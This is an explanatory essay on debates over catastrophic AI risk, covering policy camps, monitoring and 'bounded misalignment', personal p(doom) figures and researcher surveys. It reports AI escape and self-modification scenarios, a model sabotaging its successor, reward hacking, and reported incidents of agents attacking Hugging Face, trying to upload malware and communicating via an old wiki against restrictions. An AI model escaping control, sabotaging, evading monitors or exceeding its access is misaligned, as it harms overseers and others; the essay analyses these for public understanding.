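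Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, summarises the book's main illustration in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* In his retelling, an AI named Sable develops a desire to escape and manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire. It gets copies of itself out of the company's computers and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. Finally it pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology, and Earth becomes uninhabitable.

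Barak objects that this story depends on a sudden jump in ability. He finds *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, much more realistic. In it, each AI model helps to build and align the next, which is more powerful but may be less trustworthy, until one model deliberately makes its successor worse. He cannot rule that out, but he thinks it is less likely than it once seemed, and that people should see warning signs if they are heading that way.

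Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on the Sable scenario. An amateur can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. Gradual progress also helps only if people can recognize the warning signs, and Barak concedes that tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. These points are reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not establish that disaster is nearly certain. That would require training to produce badly wrong aims in practically every case and every method of detecting or containing them to fail, and nobody has shown either.

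If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an enforceable worldwide ban is the only preparation that matters, and their institute has drafted a treaty for one. According to the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in Congress in September 2026. A ban would be hard to enforce. Barak points out that a developer might disguise training as the ordinary running of a finished model, and that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power.

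### Slow down and build differently

Bengio once expected superhuman AI to take between 20 and 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. He does not claim to know that disaster is likely, but he recommended "agnostic prudence" because he could not tell whether some unseen obstacle stood in the way, and the possible harm included extinction. He thinks governments should treat AI as they treat pandemics, which they prepare for without knowing when the next one will come.

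Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, stresses that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones because many copies of a model can each learn from different material and then pool the results. Bengio explains that computers can exchange trillions of learned values, while people share what they know through language at a few bits per second. A digital system can therefore learn from far more than any person could read in a lifetime.

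Bengio says that understanding what people want is different from acting on it, in answer to the common argument that a superhuman system would be clever enough to understand. Companies understand the purpose of tax and safety laws, and they still look for loopholes.

His remedy is a different kind of AI system. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". Unlike an ordinary AI agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal, a Scientist AI would have no goals in the world and would only explain and predict. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Where plausible theories disagreed, the system should report uncertainty instead of confidently picking one.

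Researchers could use the Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and plan experiments. It could also act as a guardrail around a less trustworthy agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm. The software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set.

Bengio's own *FAQ* raises the most serious difficulty with Scientist AI. He says that people can easily turn a system without goals into an agent, as the makers of Auto-GPT did with OpenAI's models in 2023. A program that accurately predicts the effects of any action would make an excellent planner, because its owner could ask about a thousand plans and carry out the best one. Companies also have good reason to sell agents, which do work that customers will pay for. Besides a safer design, Bengio wants to limit access to superhuman systems until developers can show that they are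 safe, and to put the most powerful ones in the hands of international bodies that work for humanity as a whole. Scientist AI might make an accidental loss of control less likely, but rules would still have to stop people from misusing it.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a smaller change, in which people and AI systems would improve AI together and developers would not aim for systems that improve themselves. The proposal assumes that some time remains before AI outdoes people at AI research. That assumption was easier to make in December 2025 than nine months later, after Amodei had warned about recursive self-improvement.

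In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He expects people to lose control at some point during rapid recursive self-improvement. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

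Security is central to Christiano's proposal. If a company built a very powerful system but held it back for safety reasons, somebody might steal it, and the company would lose its chance to go slowly. He therefore wants the laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. His fears are clearly not a reaction to this year's news, but this also means that much of his case rests on theory he already held rather than on what the newest models have done.

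Barak doubts that a pause would automatically provide useful time. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have taken decades to respond to climate change, and AI may be more like climate change. Companies forbidden to train new models might compete harder for customers before the ban ended, and a pause could entrench the current leaders. For him, the most convincing reason to pause is that research on safety and alignment could catch up. Christiano's reason is similar, with the further advantage of a fairly clear end point, since outside experts can test whether a laboratory is secure.

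Researchers also disagree about when to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) later brought together two forecasters, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*. The subtitle quotes their conversation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a pause could be wasted if it came too early. Christiano would answer that waiting is worse if the dangerous period is only months away.

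### Adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained part of it. They think both utopians and pessimists wrongly treat AI as something like a separate species. The word "normal" has caused some confusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable. A sympathetic writer in Prospect still disliked the word because it suggests that AI systems behave in ways people already understand.

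Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a technology, innovation (developing useful products with it) and diffusion (people and organisations changing how they work). Laboratories can speed up invention, but diffusion depends on law, training, trust and habit, and usually takes decades.

Poor reliability is one of the obstacles. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says an agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it almost useless for unattended work. Standard tests give both agents the same score. His team measured 10 to 12 aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply over that time, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage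 points.

He also denies that recursive self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. The term could describe a program that tests thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which computer scientists have had for years, or a system that replaces hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Even such a system would face limits outside the laboratory. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster.

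These arguments are mainly about jobs and economic growth. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts them but thinks the risks of AI are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government powers, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), replying to him in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse, and they need a separate argument to address it.

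Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) works better than nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands). Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the techniques are public, and freely available models are only months behind the best. Governments that tried to stop the spread would need ever more control over what people may build and publish. People who want a halt reply that advanced chips could be a bottleneck like uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but a weak way to keep capabilities from spreading.

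Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is software security. For years, programs called "fuzzers" have found flaws faster than any person by feeding software odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download one, but defenders adopted them widely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems, so the tools made software safer. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would obstruct the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Those measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They admit that the transition may be painful for hospitals, schools and power grids, and that the US government is bad at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires.

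Resilience works less well against loss of control. Defenders coped with fuzzers because they had the same tools as the attackers. A superintelligence acting against people would, by definition, be more capable than anything they could use against it, unless they had another superintelligence they could trust. Narayanan answers that people should never give AI systems that much authority. He says a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned. Limiting AI's authority is a reasonable policy goal, but it offers less protection against systems that take access nobody gave them.

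That possibility became much more concrete in the summer of 2026. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In other cases, agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. Many safety researchers saw these incidents as an alignment crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between that view and the one common among cybersecurity specialists.

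They have also adjusted their general position, or at least its emphasis. In July Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, possibly through recursive self-improvement. By November he and two colleagues were founding a research organisation to look for signs of such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society. They also say resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central.

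This keeps the theory compatible with almost any benchmark result, which would be a weakness if they had not also said what would count against it. They give AI agents open-ended research problems and ask experts to judge the resulting papers. In the first round, the experts firmly rejected the papers. But those results date from July, and considerably stronger models came out in September. Narayanan's claim in July that AI creativity lags far behind human creativity looks especially vulnerable. He allowed for exceptions in narrow fields such as Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. In one major exception, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. A proof is easier to check than most research, so the result fits his distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks, though a person or an AI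 still has to think of the proof.

### Carry on

LeCun has long argued that people who fear extinction wrongly assume that today's language models are close to human intelligence and that an intelligent system would want to dominate. He thinks language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot get it from text alone. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that works on "world models", which learn how things behave from video and other sensory data. He also thinks that evolution gave social animals the drive to dominate, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The future systems he favours would plan their actions to satisfy objectives their designers specified, including guardrails.

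He has compared demanding early safety rules for AI to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. Engineers made jets safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them, which nobody could have done before the jet engine existed. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Like Andreessen, he has since accused some large companies of seeking regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. He also argues that slowing AI down carries a risk, because AI could help humanity survive other dangers, such as pandemics.

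The attack on Hugging Face gave this camp a concrete example of the harm restriction can do. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download. Ng's education company publishes the newsletter, whose writer described a similar experience. A ban on powerful open models would have left Hugging Face without the model it used.

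Alarm may also distort public debate. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that talk of rogue minds and utopia misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, similarly criticises a viral post in which Patel described OpenAI's agents as "secret AI civilizations". Marcus credits the neuroscientist Anil Seth with spotting the problem first. But Seth also said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers must massively improve their testing and containment, and Sinha wants effective regulation. These critics object to how people describe the danger, and none of them offers much support for carrying on as before.

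Bengio used to make an argument very like LeCun's, with the Wright brothers in place of jets. He gave it up when ChatGPT passed 100 million users, because the technology was by then already in wide use. A more basic problem with the analogy is that a plane crash leaves the engineers alive to study the wreck. Trial and error works very well as long as society survives the errors, and LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against LeCun, because language models of the kind he considers a dead end did harm without any drive to dominate. They also count against the idea that society could not survive one such failure and learn from it, since OpenAI's engineers were able to study what went wrong.

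Carrying on implies ordinary engineering work, such as more tests and better containment. It also implies regulating harmful uses instead of limiting research, and releasing open models that defenders can run themselves.

### How an optimist at OpenAI imagines failure

Barak doesn't fit entirely into any of these camps. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well. In a July 2026 essay, he considers misuse, loss of control, the seizure of power by a few people, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states as possible causes of a bad outcome. He guesses that a bad outcome would come from a mixture of causes, which he calls a "hot mess". He compares it with the First World War, which no government had meant to become a four-year global conflict.

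In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Protests slow the building of data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and the security services. Rumours spread about what those models can do, partly because one or two have acted in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

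Several of the steps that lead to disaster in this story are precautions, and no superintelligence turns on humanity. Barak sees much the same dilemma as Altman between concentrating AI and spreading it widely, and he especially worries about remedies that reserve the best systems for a trusted few.

He is optimistic about alignment because of what he calls "bounded misalignment". When present models go wrong, he says, they still do something related to the task. They follow an instruction literally but miss its intent, or pursue the task so single-mindedly that they ignore obvious limits. They do not generally pretend to do one thing while secretly working towards something unrelated. If that is right, developers can use one model to watch another, because the two share no plan to protect. Better monitoring would then catch more failures, but it would be useless if all the monitors were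 conspiring.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly fit this description, since they were trying to get a better score on the task OpenAI had given them. The agents that exchanged messages through an old wiki are more worrying for Barak, because they coordinated in a way the rules forbade. His claim concerns a monitor with different instructions from the model it watches, so this was not a fair test of it, but developers would still be unwise to assume that monitors are independent.

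He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink under recursive self-improvement, since it is very unlikely to stay the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods would make it grow, at least where it matters. Nobody has yet measured misalignment well enough to settle the question.

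### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about how fast AI will advance, but speed explains less than one might expect. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Patel reports that they agreed the gap was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the only real question in the debate is whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. That goes too far, because the limits Narayanan describes on clinical trials and weather forecasts would apply even to a machine with every human ability.

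Physical limits give more reason to doubt the hopes for AI than the fears. The title of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up the case against an all-powerful machine. But clinical trials delay new treatments, not the release of a pathogen, and Bengio observes that a virus could destroy humanity without having any intelligence. Bottlenecks may therefore delay AI's benefits by decades but some of its dangers by much less.

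Barak and LeCun both count on people to learn from failures before a fatal one. The summer of 2026 partly tested this. OpenAI published two technical reports, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, urged every company to rethink how it secures agents. But *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose the earlier wiki incident, and experts then argued about whether the most popular account used misleading language. A warning is useful only if outsiders hear about it and broadly agree on what happened. In Yudkowsky and Soares’s view, even perfect warnings would not show that the next, stronger system was safe.

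Better evidence would not remove every disagreement, because the camps also differ over who should bear the burden of proof and what kinds of control are acceptable. Bengio would restrict superhuman systems until somebody shows that they are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions on demonstrated harm, especially when they affect people who have done nothing wrong. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2% could still disagree about whether restrictions are justified. Barak would not accept a safe and prosperous world in which a small unelected group controlled everyone else, and Narayanan objects to AI bosses even if they behave perfectly. Some advocates of a halt might accept a lot of central control if the alternative was extinction.

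| Position | Key premise | Preparation implied |
|---|---|---|
| Halt (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and there would be no second attempt | An enforceable worldwide ban, with inspection of large computing sites |
| Slow down and build differently (Bengio, Hinton, Christiano) | Superhuman AI may come soon, and nobody yet knows how to control it | Secure laboratories, alignment research, systems without goals of their own, international oversight |
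| Adapt (Narayanan, Kapoor) | Institutions change slowly, and dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do | Stronger cyber and biological defences, reformed institutions, limits on the authority people give to AI |
| Carry on (LeCun, Ng) | Extinction is far-fetched, and engineers can correct faults as they appear | Ordinary safety engineering, rules on harmful uses, open models for defenders |

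## What does a personal p(doom) figure mean?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many people in this debate sum up their fears with this one percentage, often without defining the catastrophe or giving a time limit.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term "p(doom)", in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about the end of the world in general, and suggested that people had consistently overestimated p(doom) because doom sells. For years the term was a half-joking shorthand among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. After Evan Hubinger's post about Jacob Coxon's resignation, the economist Tim Harford (2026) called the term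 "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### The spread of published figures

| Person | Year | Figure | What the figure is for | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity, with no date | Press report |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Post on X |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | ABC News, Australia |
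| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | She herself dies from AI before 2100 | Interview |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios interview |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | Written interview on LessWrong |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 2026 | 50% | Doom, if somebody builds superintelligence | Post on X |
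| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 2024 | Over 99% | AI destroys human civilisation within 100 years | Lex Fridman's podcast |

The quotations from Bengio, Krakovna and Legg appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Hardly any two of these people were answering the same question, though sorting their figures by size makes it look as if they were. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover anything from a ruined economy to extinction. Legg assumed that human-level AI had arrived, and Irving assumed superintelligence. Compiled lists make the confusion worse. At least one popular online list dates Legg's range to 2025, although he gave it in 2011, when the best AI systems could barely label photographs.

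Hubinger's estimate is unusually clear because he specifies an event and a deadline. Even so, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his phrase "within the next decade" but restates the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Her version covers less than half the time, which makes the belief considerably more alarming.

### Paul Christiano: damage, takeover and death

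In April 2023, after people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, Paul Christiano published a list of separate estimates. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within the same ten years at 20%. The following week, The Independent reported that he saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom", which a reader could easily have taken to mean a 50% chance of everyone dying.

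The smaller estimates show what he had in mind:

- The 22% for a takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that people build and 7% for later systems that those AI systems build.
- The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, during the upheaval that powerful AI brings.

If every takeover and those other mass deaths count as irreversible damage, they account for 31 of the 46 percentage points. The other 15 cover futures in which AI never takes over and most people survive, but humanity has still permanently damaged its prospects. A single figure for doom does not show this third possibility.

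Christiano later explained that by "most humans" he meant more than half. His chance of literal extinction in that period should therefore be no higher than 20%, and is probably lower, although people often treat the 20% as his estimate for extinction. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. His figure for doom is about a quarter of Christiano's, but his figure for extinction is nearly half of Christiano's for mass death, so the two are closer on whether people will die than on doom overall.

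Christiano's estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. In reply to a reader, he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build at 15%, rising to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies would want their products to work properly anyway.

He warned readers not to take any of these numbers too seriously. He might say 33% one day and 66% the next without having learned anything new, and he suggested treating his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% figure had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

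He became more worried between 2023 and 2026, and by September 2026 he thought the danger was acute. The roughly 10% he gave that November, the headline figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), is lower than his 46% from 2023, but it covers only a takeover, and only one year. A 10% risk in each of five years would add up to about 41%, though he has not said that the risk would stay constant.

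### Geoffrey Hinton: his own view and everyone else's

Hinton gave two estimates in the same answer at a June 2024 session with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but he usually did not say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the higher figure, which it labels as his personal estimate, while news reports usually give only the lower one.

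It is reasonable for Hinton to have two numbers. If several capable colleagues have seen the same evidence and are less alarmed, he has some reason to think he has made a mistake. The lower range is probably the better guide to what he would bet on. The higher figure is more useful to somebody collecting opinions, because it reflects only his own judgement. Suppose three experts privately think the risk is 60%, 10% and 5%, then talk and each adopt the average of 25%. An outsider who asks them afterwards hears the same answer three times and may think they strongly agree, although their own estimates differed widely.

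It is also unclear which event Hinton's lower range refers to. TechSpot quotes him giving 10% to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", while The Conversation reports the same range for human extinction within three decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. These outcomes could share one probability only if each almost always came with the others, and Christiano's estimates show that at least one expert thinks they would not. Some of the variation may come from journalists' paraphrases. Hinton does not seem to care much about the exact number. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed all of Hinton's predictions as wrong, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific.

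### Yoshua Bengio: a figure with parts

Bengio told ABC News in July 2023 that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. He based this on several estimates, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI systems or people using them would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, which is above his answer of 20%, so something else must have lowered it. The obvious candidate is the chance that people would successfully defend themselves, which is also the last step in the calculation he suggests in his *FAQ*. To reach 20%, he would have to think that such an attack leads to catastrophe between 40% and 80% of the time, depending on how far above 50% his second input was.

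The inputs are guesses too, so this method does not make the 20% accurate, but it lets other people see which inputs they disagree with him about and change them. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2023 has raised the first input from 50% to 90%, and who keeps the other inputs the same, should raise the estimate from 20% to 36%. Someone who has become more confident in society's defences should lower it.

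Bengio has since repeated his warning. In an October 2025 interview, reported in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he said that machines with goals of preserving themselves could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. "Could" is compatible with 2% or 60%, so readers can't tell from this warning whether his estimate is still 20%.

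### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner distinguish two probabilities that public debate tends to confuse. The first, p(doom), typically means the probability of human extinction during this century. The second, p(doom|TAI), is the probability of extinction given that transformative AI (TAI) has arrived, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

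The same distinction applies to superintelligence. If S stands for somebody building superintelligence this century, then:

P(doom) = P(doom|S) × P(S) + P(doom|no S) × P(no S)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence being built this century and a 50% chance of doom if it is. That gives a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of doom from superintelligence. If weaker AI carries a 1% risk in the other 60% of cases, that adds 0.6 percentage points. This person could honestly give their p(doom) as 50% or about 21%, depending on whether they thought they were being asked about the risk if superintelligence is built or the overall risk this century.

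Another person might get 20% from an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 25% chance that it ends in disaster. Their overall figures would be almost the same, but if a company announced a superintelligence tomorrow, the first person would put the danger at 50% and the second at 25%. Irving's 50% and Hubinger's "over 10%" might likewise be consistent, since Hubinger also had to allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system within ten years, or that it takes longer than that to cause a disaster.

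A p(doom) figure also depends on an unstated assumption about how much people will do to prevent disaster. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects single figures but objects to them for this reason. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but will not. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, people may give up on measures that would have worked.

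### Gut feelings and vague words

According to Axios, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Huang was harsher the following month, telling the interviewer Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific.

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. When Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, says 10%, most people assume that it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that the number can mislead people who do not know how it was reached. Hubinger cannot check his figure the way weather forecasters check theirs, by looking back at thousands of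 10% forecasts to see whether it rained on about a tenth of those days.

This problem applies equally to low estimates. LeCun's figure implies he would expect to be wrong less than once in 10,000 such judgements, and he has no record of predicting extinctions either. He has also said that any guess is a wild guess. Lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it does not show that the risk is close to zero.

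Some critics suspect that a p(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that takes AI risk seriously. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), Tim Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, writes that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. He does not hold that view and is very unsure what to think. Yudkowsky and Soares complain in their supplement that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

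Friends and colleagues probably influence each other's estimates, and Hinton is open about letting others influence his. But if people gave figures only to show which group they belong to, it would be hard to explain why the fellow prizewinners LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are so far apart. The choice of who gets quoted is a more serious problem. All the researchers in the supplement had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and several gave figures of 50% or more, whereas the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers that year was 5%.

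Phrases, the usual alternative to numbers, have their own defects. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many experts make predictions so vague that nobody can hold them to account. Tetlock's solution was to require a measurable event and a deadline. Christiano's statements in the autumn of 2026 show what a number adds. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could have taken that to mean a 1% or a 40% chance, within a month or within five years. His later estimate of about 10% within a year may be wrong, but it makes his belief much clearer.

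Even a clear extinction forecast is hard to test. Suppose humanity is still alive in ten years. Someone who had put the chance of extinction by then at 99% gave survival a 1% chance, while someone who had said 10% gave it 90%, so survival would favour the second forecast by 90 to 1. But it would favour a forecast of 0.01% over one of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1, because both people expected humanity to survive. Unlike the most extreme pessimists, most people in the table are therefore not taking a real risk with their reputations.

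Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but did not seriously consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a correct p(doom) would still need to know whether to expect an engineered disease, a war or a takeover.

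Forecasts about the steps before a disaster are more useful in this respect, and people can check them. Bengio's estimate for human-level AI can be checked in 2033. If developers have not slowed down, it should be clear by November 2027 whether anyone has built the superintelligence to which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance. One result cannot show whether one in three was the right figure, but the results of twenty such forecasts would start to show whether he tends to worry too much or too little.

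## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Lists of p(doom) figures mostly quote people who are well known for their views on AI, while surveys also reach thousands of lesser-known researchers. In the largest survey that asked researchers for a probability, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The headline figures from other surveys range from 3% to 25%, largely because their organisers asked different questions or different people.

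### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. People usually quote the 2023 survey. Its results appeared in January 2024 in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the journal version followed in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

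The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses did not work. Of the people with a working address, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question in October 2023. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Offering $50 brought in substantially more replies in a pilot, so the team offered it to everyone.

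A computer assigned most of the questions at random, so each participant saw only some of them. This kept the survey to about 16 minutes and let the team look for framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording or format of a question. If two random groups get different wordings and their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording is probably responsible.

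One of these effects shifted the forecast by 69 years. Some participants estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and they suggest that even the average of many researchers' answers may not be an accurate guide.

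### Four versions of the question about disaster

The team wrote three versions of a question about extinction and gave each participant one of them. In the basic version, the team asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second version had a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year time limit to the basic version.

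Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. They had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
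| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| "Extremely bad" effects, if machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Across the three extinction questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The highest share must be for the question about control, because its median answer was 10%, which means at least half of that group gave 10% or more. The median for the other two questions was 5%, so fewer than half of those groups did.

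Researchers who were asked how likely people's inability to control AI is to destroy humanity gave higher answers than those who were asked about advances in AI generally. A similar group had done the same in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because the first event is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The medians, 10% and 5%, exaggerate the effect, though. People like round numbers and few of them answer 7%, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10% when the share who say 10% or more passes half. The means differ by only about three percentage points.

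### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is (0 + 1 + 5 + 15 + 60) ÷ 5 = 16.2%. The first row of the table has the same median and mean, and the real answers are skewed in the same way, with many small numbers and a long tail of large ones. If the most worried researcher went from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% but the median would stay at 5%.

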